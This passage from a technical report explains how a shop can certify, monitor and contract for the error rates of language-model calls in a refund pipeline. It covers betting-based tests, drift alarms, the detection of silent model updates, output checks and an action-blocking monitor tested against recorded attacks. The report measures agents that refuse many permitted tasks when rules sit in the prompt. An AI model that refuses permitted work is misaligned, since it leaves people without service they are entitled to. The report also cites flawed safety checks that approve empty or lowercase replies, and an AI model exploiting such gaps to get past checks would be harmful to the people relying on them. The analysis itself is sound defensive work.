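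Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ × [ 1 + λ (b − fᵢ) ],

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct label. The stake λ can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − b). She may change it between emails, as long as she sets it before she sees the next result.

If the error rate is b or higher, she can't gain on average, so her expected wealth never exceeds €1. Suppose she plans to stop at €20. If she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, her expected wealth would be above €1, which is impossible. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states this for any threshold:

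P( W ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

The shop can therefore look after every email and issue a 95% certificate as soon as the wealth reaches €20. With b = 1% and λ = 0.909, a correct label adds about 0.9% to her wealth and a failure takes 90% of it. One possible sequence, with a single failure on email 201, is:

| Emails so far | Failures so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | €1.00 |
| 100 | 0 | €2.47 |
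| 200 | 0 | €6.11 |
| 201 | 1 | €0.61 |
| 300 | 1 | €1.50 |
| 400 | 1 | €3.70 |
| 500 | 1 | €9.15 |
| 587 | 1 | €20.10, so the shop issues the certificate |

Without the failure, she would have reached €20 after 332 emails. With the largest possible stake, she would reach €20 after 299, the same number as in the fixed test, but she would lose all her money if a single email failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that Wald's R is also a special case of this bet, with the stake λ = (p₀ − p₁) / (p₀(1 − p₀)), which is 0.909 here.

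The stake affects how soon a good component gets its certificate, but not the 5% limit. With λ = 0.909, a component with a true error rate of 0.1% needs about 445 emails on average. A rate of 0.5% is also within the 1% bound, but at that rate the bet loses money on average, so the component will probably never get a certificate. With λ = 0.505, the same component would need about 1,900 emails. A shop that can't guess the true rate can put 50 cents on each stake. Its total wealth is then at least €20 once either bet has grown 40-fold.

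Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, spread the money evenly over all possible error rates. The shop can then read off an upper bound at any moment, without choosing a limit in advance. But much of the money goes on rates that are far too high, so reaching a 1% bound takes 984 emails without a failure.

### What the certificate assumes

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the outcomes don't have to be independent, but under the claim she bets against, each email's failure probability must be at least b given everything that has happened so far. In their example of a violation, one coin toss decides whether all tasks succeed or all fail. Before the toss, every task has a 50% chance of success, so a claim that the agent does better than 50% is false. But if the coin lands on success, a player who gains 50% on each correct result passes €20 after eight tasks, so the test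 issues a false certificate half the time.

A certificate is evidence only against the claim that the failure probability was at least 1% on every email so far. If the rate varies, a component could get a certificate based on a few hundred easy emails in August and then fail on 3% of emails in September. The shop can treat the certificate as a bound on the current rate only if it assumes that the rate has stayed roughly constant.

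Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their software on 8,000 simulated streams of 500 tasks each. The agent failed on exactly 20% of tasks, so any certificate that it failed less often was false. The test issued false certificates in 4.71% of streams at the worst of the six stakes they tried, below the 5% limit. Ville's inequality already guarantees this limit, so the simulation mainly checks that the software works.

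They also report that the average time to certification ranged from about 15 to 404 tasks, depending on the stake, and conclude that a bad stake can slow the test by a factor of 28. But these are times to false certification, because no agent in the simulation deserved a certificate. The stake with the 15-task average is a poor one. With that stake, an agent that fails on 10% of tasks would lose money on average, whereas with a stake tuned for that agent, it would earn a certificate after about 80 tasks.

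### Noticing that the rate has risen

In another of their tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues fed the program 340 failures in a row after the wealth had crossed the threshold at task 14. The certificate stayed in force, as intended, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches the threshold, and later losses can't undo a crossing. But a green light for this certificate on the shop's dashboard would stay on even if every later email failed.

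To notice a rise, the shop needs another bet, this time against the claim that the error rate is at most b. The wealth update becomes

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ × [ 1 + λ (fᵢ − b) ],

so failures now make money and correct labels lose a little. The shop raises an alarm at €20. If the rate never exceeds b, the chance that a false alarm ever occurs is at most 5%.

The delay before a justified alarm is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the growth rate, which is the average gain in the logarithm of the wealth per result. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses this rule to estimate a delay of 67 steps in a small example. If the error rate rises from p₀ to p₁ and the stake is tuned to that rise, the growth rate is

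g = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln( (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) ).

For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, g is 0.000387, and ln 20 / 0.000387 is about 7,700 labelled outputs. If the operator labels 1% of the traffic, collecting that many takes about 770,000 calls.

| Rise in the error rate | Labelled outputs before the alarm | Calls, with 1% labelled | Extra failures in those calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 7,700 | 770,000 | 770 |
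| 0.1% to 0.5% | 740 | 74,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 210 | 21,000 | 190 |
| 1% to 2% | 770 | 77,000 | 770 |

At 200 emails a day, the shop would notice the smallest of these rises after 39 days if it labelled every email, and after more than ten years if it labelled 1% of them. With full labelling, it would notice a sudden tenfold rise in about a day. Monitoring can therefore catch a component that has broken, but a small shop can't rely on it to catch a doubling of a very low error rate.

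The table assumes that the error rate rises when the bet begins. While the component works well, the player slowly loses money. After 10,000 labelled emails at 0.1%, she typically has about 5 cents left, and detecting a rise to 0.2% then takes about 15,700 labels instead of 7,700. The shop can start a new bet with one euro every month, but each bet has its own chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance at 5% a year, the shop must wait until one of the twelve bets reaches €240 before raising an alarm, which lengthens the delays in the table by about 80%. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% would then take more labels than a month's mail can supply, so monthly restarts are better suited to larger rises.

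### Choosing which outputs to audit

If the shop can label only two emails a day and picks them at random from all mail, it will label few from the rare classes. Suppose scans make up 10% of the mail and call 2's error rate on them rises from 5% to 10%. The alarm needs about 145 labelled scans to detect the rise. Random picks include about one scan every five days, so detection would take two years. If one of the two daily picks is always a scan, detection takes about five months. With separate alarms for two classes, each gets half the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm, and the number of scans needed rises to about 180.

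The shop can also audit suspicious outputs more often, for example those with low confidence. It must then record the probability q of picking each email and count a failure as 1/q failures, as in importance sampling. Suppose the shop labels 9.1% of the most suspicious tenth of its mail and 0.1% of the rest, which is 1% of the mail in total.

This way, an alarm about a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 85,000 emails instead of 770,000 if all the failures are in the suspicious tenth. If they are all in the rest, it takes about 7.7 million.

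For a certificate, the same audit is worse than a uniform one, even if it never finds a failure. A failure among the rarely labelled emails would count as 1,000 failures, so the stake has to be small enough for the player to survive one. Certifying a 1% bound then takes at least 300,000 emails and 3,000 labels, while a uniform audit of 1% of the mail could do it with 30,000 emails and 300 labels.

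Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, study this problem for a developer who wants to know whether a new model version is more accurate. A model grader predicts each outcome, and people label some of them. The usual advice is to label mostly the cases where the grader is unsure, because that minimises the variance of the estimate. In their tests, this approach needed more labels as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. When the grader is more confident, people label fewer of the cases it is confident about, so an unexpected outcome there would carry a larger weight and the stakes have to shrink. The authors instead label every case with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

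The shop can split its labels between a uniform sample for certificates and a sample of suspicious answers for alarms. Neither sample should include the emails that call 2 declined to answer. People read those emails anyway, so labeling them takes no extra work, but the labels don't show how often call 2 is wrong when it answers.

### Few labels and late labels

A model grader can also reduce the number of human labels needed for monitoring, with the corrections described earlier. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined one human label with 15 model-graded outputs at each time step. Its method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the rate before deployment by more than a set tolerance.

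In their language-model test, a small model answered exam questions, and from step 200 the researchers added questions too hard for it. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the average alarm came at step 450. The gain is modest, and most of their tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so lowering that chance to 5% would mean longer delays. Errors were also frequent in this test, and a grader helps much less when they are rare.

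The average error rate since deployment also reacts slowly to changes in an old system. If a component's error rate doubles after a year, the average is only 50% higher a year later. Restarting the bets regularly avoids this problem.

Some labels arrive late because a mistake comes to light only when a customer complains or the accounts don't balance. It's better to wait a fixed time, such as 30 days, before counting any email, because otherwise a recent email would count as correct before the customer has had time to complain. The wait delays any alarm by the same amount. Complaints are also one-sided, since a customer wrongly refused a refund will write again, but one who received €190 instead of €19 may not. The shop therefore still needs to audit a random sample of emails.

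### Changes in the input mix

The shop can watch the mix of classes without labels, because the program computes the class of every email. If scans rose from 10% to 30% of the mail, a bet on the share of scans would raise an alarm after about 20 emails. The class-conditional bounds would still hold after this shift.

The inputs within a class can also change. New emails about gift cards may pass the test for "short English emails" just as the old emails did. The shop could set alarms for changes in other features, such as length or vocabulary, but these are hard to interpret because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a change in the statistics of the data isn't necessarily harmful. In their image test, a method that used no labels never raised an alarm, although the error rate had passed the limit.

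### Is it still the same model?

A supplier can change the model, software or hardware behind an interface without changing the version name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes such changes from substitution, where the supplier serves a different model. One tool it describes can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy from eight questions, but recognising a model doesn't show whether its configuration is the one the shop tested. The paper also cites a finding that software-only tests don't reliably detect subtle substitutions.

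*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap check for changes in a model. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one text fragment in reply, and records the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely fragments. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method averages the logarithms of the probabilities over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. To test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, it shuffles the results between the periods many times and recalculates the difference each time.

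This method told changed models from unchanged ones better than two alternatives that compare answers, in a test on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the alternatives.

The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody has confirmed the changes. Of the four suppliers the researchers contacted, two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

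If that rate is typical, a component uses the same model for a little over a year on average. The shop needs five months of mail to certify a 0.01% bound, so the certificate might be valid for only a few months longer than it took to obtain.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway return the probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a similar test that an ordinary API user can run. All these methods detect that something has changed, but they don't show whether the error rate has changed. An alarm is therefore a reason to test again. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the component is unchanged, since a supplier could recognise the test prompt or change something that affects only longer replies.

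### Checking a new version against the old one

When a supplier announces that it will retire a version, the shop has time to run the old and new versions on the same emails. If both versions give an email the same label, both are right or both are wrong, so that email doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, therefore has people label only the emails on which the versions disagree.

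Suppose the two versions of call 1 differ on 60 of 3,000 emails. A person reads those 60 and finds that only the new version is right on 35, only the old one on 15, and neither on 10. The new version's observed error rate is lower by (35 − 15)/3,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions had agreed on all 3,000, the shop could extend its certificate to the new version without labeling any emails by adding 0.1 percentage points to the old bound, as long as it allows for the uncertainty in both numbers.

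In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. When labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 with random labelling. Most of the tests used conventional classifiers, and the language models tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters. The theory also requires outputs that a program can compare exactly, so it suits calls 1 and 2 but not free-form replies.

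After a silent update, the shop can no longer call the old version. If it stored its inputs and outputs, it can send last month's emails through the interface again and compare the new labels with the stored ones.

A supplier's description of an update is a poor guide to what has changed. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned models for a stated purpose, such as answering medical questions, and checked where decisions changed. With a common fine-tuning method, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions concerned the stated subject. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions on other subjects, while accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points. A shop that looked only at its average error rate would miss these changes, although many customers would get different answers.

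### Variation caused by the server

An unchanged model can also give different replies to the same prompt because of tiny rounding differences on the server. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that this can happen even when the server handles one request at a time. In one case, the default software for part of the calculation changed a fragment's score from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another fragment ahead and changed the rest of the reply. Batching increases the variation. With ordinary batching, 53% of pairs of runs produced identical text when only the accompanying requests changed. In a separate check, two of 188 requests to use a tool resulted in a different tool call.

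If the load on the server varies during the test as it does in normal use, the measured error rate already includes these effects. But if the shop tests the component at night and its customers write at noon, the conditions differ, and the two error rates can differ by at most the share of outputs that change between them. If 2 in 188 outputs changed, or about 1%, a 1% bound measured at night might be a 2% bound at noon. The shop can avoid this by spreading its tests over the day.

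This variation also affects comparisons between versions, because some disagreements would occur without any update. Usama and Qadir measure this baseline rate of disagreement by running the unchanged model with different batches. In open-ended chat, 11–21% of replies changed in substance, so they couldn't certify for any update that such replies were unchanged. For multiple-choice decisions, the baseline rate was low enough to allow certificates that at most 5% of decisions outside the stated subject had changed.

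Qi and colleagues removed the variation on their own servers by fixing the shape of the calculation for requests that need repeatable outputs. Outputs were identical in all their tests, and in one setup the method took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching. The guarantee applies to one combination of hardware, software and batch size, so changing any of these requires a new check.

### After an alarm

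The right response depends on what the alarm has shown:

| Alarm | What it means | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of classes has changed | The class bounds may still hold, but the average has changed | Recalculate the average and recalibrate any threshold set on the old mix |
| The model may have changed | The certificate may describe a component that no longer exists | Suspend the certificate, rerun stored emails and label the disagreements |
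| The error rate has risen in a class | The bound for that class is probably false | Withdraw that certificate and send the class to a person or a fallback |

Having people handle the emails is a good first response to an alarm because the shop can easily reverse it if the alarm is false. At two minutes per email, handling all 200 daily emails by hand takes less than seven hours. A service with a million calls a day can't handle them by hand, so it needs an automatic fallback, such as simple rules or an older model, with its own certificate.

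The shop can also make call 2 abstain more by raising its confidence threshold. This takes effect immediately but doesn't restore the guarantee, because the change that caused the alarm may have changed how often call 2 is wrong at a given confidence score. Salem and colleagues found that an old threshold let through almost three times as many errors after the prompt changed. The shop has to recalibrate the threshold on emails received after the change before it can issue a new certificate.

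A certificate should expire even if no alarm has gone off, because small rises in the error rate can go unnoticed for years. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that systems continuously requalify for their certificates, but they did not measure how quickly an old certificate becomes unreliable. For a 1% bound, the shop can issue a new certificate from two days of mail if no failure occurs. For a 0.1% bound, it needs about 3,000 newly labelled emails per renewal, so renewing monthly means labelling half its mail for as long as it uses the call.

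## What infrastructure and agreements would a guarantee need?

A certificate protects customers only if the shop's program checks, for every email, that the certificate applies. If the shop buys call 2 from a supplier, it also needs a legal agreement about who pays when the error rate exceeds the bound.

### The parts in the order an email meets them

A refund request on its way through call 2 would meet seven parts:

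1. The class test assigns the email to an input class. If that class has no valid certificate, the program sends the email to a person without calling the model.
2. A version pin fixes the component. The program requests one named model version. It also calculates a fingerprint (a short code that depends on a file's contents) of the prompt template and the parser, and compares it with the one on the certificate. If somebody has edited the prompt, the fingerprints differ and the call doesn't run.
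3. Output checks test the reply with ordinary code, for example whether the order number belongs to the sender's account.
4. The abstention route sends the email to a person if the reply fails a check or its confidence score is below the threshold.
5. A log stores the email, the full prompt, the versions, the raw reply, the result of every check and the action that followed.
6. Audit sampling picks random emails for a person to grade. The program should draw them only after it has acted, so that it can't treat audited emails differently.
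7. A registry lists every certificate as valid, suspended, void or expired. Audits and alarms update the list, and the program reads it at step 1.

Abstention requires spare staff time. If call 2 normally refuses 10 emails a day and a model update lowers its confidence scores, refusals could rise to 60 a day overnight. At two minutes each, staff would need two hours a day to handle them instead of 20 minutes. A shop without those two hours may be tempted to lower the threshold, and the certificate would then no longer apply.

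Storing only the extracted values would save space but make the log much less useful. The shop needs the full prompts to rerun old emails after an unannounced model update. If it changes its written rules, it also needs the raw replies for regrading. But the emails contain personal data, so the shop may have to delete them long before it has collected the three years of mail that a very low bound on the error rate can require.

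### A certificate for call 2

A certificate for call 2 might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Prompt template 7, one named model version, temperature 0, parser version 3 |
| Input class | Emails without attachments, with at most 200 words, that version 5 of the language detector labels "English" |
| Operational profile | September's emails in this class that call 1 labelled as refund requests |
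| Failure criterion | Version 4 of the shop's written rules for order numbers and amounts |
| Bound | The failure probability is at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | One planned test of 773 randomly drawn emails, with 3 failures allowed and 2 found. A person graded every reply |
| Assumptions | New emails come from the same profile, the supplier still serves the tested model, and the grader made no mistakes |
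| Not covered | Scans, other languages, errors by calls 1 and 3, and senders who choose their emails to make the call fail |
| Expiry | 31 December |

Two failures in 773 tests give an exact upper bound of about 0.81% on the error rate. The shop claims 1%, which leaves a reserve of about 0.19 percentage points, enough to cover a change in 0.1% of the emails in this class.

The certificate should also list the changes that end it:

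| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| New prompt, model version, setting or parser | Void, because the component is new |
| New rule for a correct answer, such as including postage in the amount | Void until somebody regrades the 773 stored replies under the new rule |
| New version of call 1 or the language detector | Suspended until the shop has counted how many of call 2's inputs changed |
| Alarm that the hosted model has changed | Suspended until the shop has tested again |
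| More scans in the mail | None, because the bound covers only typed English emails |

### What agent programs enforce today

The output checks in step 3 enforce part of call 2's behavioural contract. Weng and colleagues studied how well existing programs do this. The code and prompts around the 496 calls in their sample contained 5,017 constraints, which fell into three levels according to how strongly the program makes them hold:

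| Level | What the program does | Example in the refund chain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Asks the model to comply and never checks | The prompt for call 2 asks for the amount in euros | about 22% |
| Code-checked | Tests the value, and rejects or repairs a bad one | The parser rejects an amount that isn't a number | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | Gives the call no means of breaking the constraint | Call 3 can't make payments, and a separate program pays at most the order total | 7.6% |

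The levels determine what the shop has to test. A model can break a prompt-only constraint on any run, so the shop has to measure how often it does. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a fault. Many prompt-only constraints could easily move up a level, since 268 of them covered things that code can check, such as the maximum length of a list.

Weng and colleagues also asked whether the constraints were sufficient. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve. A second agent derived the necessary constraints from that description without seeing the code, and other agents compared them with what the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the work. Of 2,699 necessary constraints, the programs did not fully enforce 63%. Code checked 82% of the calls both before and after the model ran, but only 5.3% of the calls had all their necessary constraints fully enforced.

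Most of these checks concern the form of a reply. STORM, a program that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a reply that begins with a lowercase "no" counts as approval. An optional safety check in Google's Gemini CLI approves an action when the model's reply is empty or unreadable. The refund chain would have the same fault if it paid out whenever call 3's reply didn't begin with "Refuse".

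The 5.3% figure adds little to the 63%. A typical call needed about four constraints, and a program that met each one 37% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all four only 2% of the time. The result also depends on which constraints the reviewers, three of the researchers, considered necessary. Only 114 of the 1,697 gaps lay on a path where a bad reply could do damage that the missing constraint would have prevented or reduced.

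Those 114 gaps belonged to 60 separate faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. A small code change stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and removed 23 of the faults completely. The study didn't measure how often any call fails, but it gives the shop a reason not to infer a low error rate just because checks exist.

### Blocking forbidden actions

ContrAgent, the monitor from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, can also check each action before the agent carries it out. Suppose a rule requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

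The researchers tested ContrAgent on 40 customer-service tasks in each of seven fields, including banking and hotels. Some tasks asked for things that the written procedures forbid. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer a leading model.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
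| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges every action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Putting the constraints in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks. It also worked less well with a weaker model, blocking only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is good evidence for moving constraints from the prompt into code.

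ContrAgent had an advantage in this test because the researchers wrote its rules from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on. In another test, they replayed recorded attacks on GPT-4o. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attackers' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. A version that learned from those attacks reduced it to 0.8%, but that result isn't evidence of how well it would stop new attacks.

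Such a monitor is a range check, so it doesn't catch a wrong amount below the order total. The shop therefore still needs an error rate for call 2.

### What model suppliers promise

Companies that sell access to models promise very little about accuracy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is" and "as available", and disclaim any warranty that outputs are accurate or that use will be uninterrupted. Customers must judge whether outputs suit their purposes and warn their own users to check factual statements.

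In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation in all important respects, but doesn't guarantee accurate content. The customer is solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives such terms, a newer version took effect in January 2026, and the clause about accuracy was still in OpenAI's business terms that July.

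Both companies' terms generally limit liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. Suppose the shop handles 73,000 emails a year, with three calls per email at one cent each, and so pays €2,190 a year. If it refunds €190 instead of €19, it loses €171, so 13 such mistakes would exceed the limit. In practice, the limit would seldom matter for wrong answers, because they don't breach the terms if the supplier never promised accuracy.

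Promises about availability are more common. *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*, by the consultancy Redress Compliance, claims that Microsoft promises 99.9% monthly uptime for its Azure OpenAI service, while the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such promise. Large customers may negotiate other terms. An uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Uptime measures only whether the service responds, so a service that misread every amount could still meet the promise.

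A certificate also depends on how long the supplier keeps a model available. *The LLM Contract Clauses That Actually Matter* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that buyers spend too much time on liability limits and too little on the supplier's right to retire a model, since a retirement forces them to test everything again. Anthropic can end its whole agreement with a customer at 30 days' notice. In that time the shop receives 6,000 emails, enough to certify a replacement model at an error rate of 0.1% across all mail, but not at 0.01%. The shop should therefore ask for a notice period at least as long as its slowest test. Collecting 299 scans at 20 a day, for example, takes 15 days.

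### Accuracy warranties and insurance

Some suppliers promise accuracy, mostly for models with one narrow task. TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-car batteries, gives car makers an accuracy guarantee backed by the reinsurer Munich Re (Carrier Management, 2022). Munich Re issued its first policy of this kind in 2018, for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The reinsurer says it will insure any type of model, including generative ones, at a premium that depends on the model's quality and stability.

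In 2026, the insurer Mosaic began offering cover of up to €15 million with Munich Re. The policy pays when a model misses an accuracy target that the supplier has agreed with its customer, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Mosaic's examples of such targets include valuing a house within 10% of its final sale price and detecting 98% of fraudulent transactions.

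Notes from the podcast Data Science Conversations mention a 100% accuracy guarantee for software that finds faults in solar panels. Such a guarantee means only that somebody pays for each error, not that the software makes none. The insurer can include the expected cost in the premium.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, guarantees the amount of useful work instead. Another AI agent reviews each finished session, decides whether the output was useful and estimates how long a human engineer would have needed (Wu 2026, *AI should earn its keep*). Cognition converts those hours into money at a standard rate. If the total is less than the customer's spending for the year, Cognition provides up to $10 million in credits.

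This is closer to payment by results than to an accuracy warranty, because code that the customer accepts may still contain mistakes. Cognition also runs the grader and compensates the customer with more use of Devin. Wu says that errors in individual time estimates average out over many tasks. This is true of random errors, but not if the grader systematically overestimates the hours.

Supporters of guarantees argue that suppliers should carry some of the risk. The opinion piece *Enterprise AI has a trust problem* (Strauss, 2026) calls for agreements that guarantee outputs instead of "best effort". *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that most suppliers of generative AI disclaim all liability for accuracy. It suggests that they run agents as a service, much as an outsourcing company would. Faegre Drinker wants the service agreements to set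 measurable targets, including error rates. A supplier that pays for errors has a reason to prevent them, and it usually knows more about its component than the buyer does.

Insurers need records that compare a model's past predictions with what happened, so Munich Re's claim that insurance can also replace long trials is doubtful. A house valuation can eventually be checked against a sale price, but an email doesn't show whether call 2 read it correctly, so the shop would have to grade a sample before anyone could insure the call. Some failure criteria are even harder to apply. In an example from Munich Re, a bank's policy covers a valuation model's mistakes if a human valuer would not have made them, so somebody has to establish what a human would have done.

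An accuracy warranty also puts a liability on the supplier's balance sheet, as Munich Re's *aiSure* page points out. An insurer can spread that risk over many customers only if their claims are largely independent. Suppose it covers 100 shops, each with a 10% chance of a €100,000 claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay €1 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims is below 1 in 1,000. If all the shops use the same model and one bad update would trigger claims from all of them, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 10% chance of paying €10 million at once.

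### The acceptance test from both sides

Suppose the shop agrees to buy call 2 from a supplier if the call handles 299 emails without a failure. The buyer risks accepting a bad component, but a component with an error rate of 1% or more passes the test at most 5% of the time. The supplier risks having a good component rejected, which happens about 78% of the time if the true error rate is 0.5% and 26% of the time if it is 0.1%.

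A supplier that wants a 95% chance of passing therefore needs a much lower error rate than the one it promises. Longer tests reduce the margin:

| Emails tested | Failures allowed | Highest true rate with a 95% chance of passing | How far below the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.017% | 58 times |
| 773 | 3 | 0.18% | 6 times |
| about 1,690 | 10 | 0.37% | 3 times |

A supplier with an error rate of 0.2% might pay to have another 1,400 emails graded, because with the longest test it would almost certainly keep the sale.

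An agreement that promises "99% accuracy" without specifying the test leaves open who must prove what after the sale. Suppose the shop audits 299 emails. If the supplier must show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the audit must find no failures. If the shop must show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 1%, the audit must find at least seven. With one to six failures, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. If the shop has it and the component's true error rate is 2%, twice the limit, the shop will fail to prove the breach about 61% of the time.

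The shop and the supplier could agree on a payment for each error instead of a pass mark. Suppose call 2 handles 20,000 refund requests a year and the supplier owes €50 per error. It would owe about €1,000 a year at an error rate of 0.1% and €10,000 at 1%, so a supplier with a better component can offer a lower price. If the shop audits only a tenth of the requests, the supplier would pay €500 for each error found, which keeps the average payment the same. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the supplier would then have about a 14% chance of owing nothing in a year and a similar chance of owing €2,000 or more.

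### Who grades, who picks the emails and who bears drift

The supplier benefits if the grader misses errors, and the buyer may benefit if the grader is too strict. If the supplier's grader misses 30% of failures, a component with a 1% error rate passes the 299-email test about 12% of the time instead of 5%. A grader who is too strict can fail a good component over one disputed reply about postage. The two sides should agree on the written grading rules before the test, use code to grade whatever it can, and have a neutral person grade the rest without knowing which component wrote each reply.

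Neither side should pick the test emails, because a supplier would prefer plain ones and a buyer looking for a discount could choose those that mention two orders. A program can draw them at random from the shop's mail after the supplier has frozen the component, so that the supplier can't adjust the prompt to them. The registry should also record every attempt, because a supplier could otherwise repeat the test on new emails until the component passes. A component with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

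Responsibility for drift depends on its cause. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the correct answer to a given input changes. The shop causes covariate shift if it starts selling gift cards, and concept drift if it decides that refunds now include postage, because the same email then has a new correct answer. The shop knows about both changes before the supplier does, so it is reasonable for the shop to pay for the new test.

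The supplier should bear the cost of changes to the model, since only it can prevent or announce them. If each class of input has its own bound, a rise in the share of scans puts neither party in breach, which avoids a common dispute. Neither party is clearly responsible for some other changes, such as customers gradually starting to write differently. The agreement can suspend the guarantee after an alarm in these cases and split the cost of a new test.

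### What law and safety standards ask

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life. The supplier must declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people.

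These rules require less than a certificate contains. They set no minimum accuracy and require neither a confidence level nor an operational profile, so a buyer could learn little about its own mail from a bare "97% accurate". The rules were due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary refund decisions.

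Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as emergency shutdowns, has used numerical limits for decades. Its general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Failure probability per demand, if demands are rare | Failures per hour, if demands are frequent | Clean tests for the upper limit per demand, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
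| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 |

The probabilities per demand apply only to a function that the system needs at most once a year, so a 0.1% bound does not by itself show that a call meets level 3. A component that handles 200 emails a day belongs in the hourly column. With an error rate of 0.1%, it fails about 0.008 times an hour, roughly 800 times the limit for level 1. To show that it met that limit, the shop would need 2.5 million tests without an error, or 34 years of mail. The limits also apply only to dangerous failures, and the standard requires careful design and review as well as a low failure rate.

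IEC 61508 predates language models, and its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them, and describes designs in which a conventional function keeps the AI within safe limits. The two bodies have been working on TS 22440, a specification meant to turn this guidance into requirements. In the refund chain, the code that refuses any refund above the order total is a simple version of such a design. Engineers can verify that code by ordinary methods, whatever the error rate of call 2.
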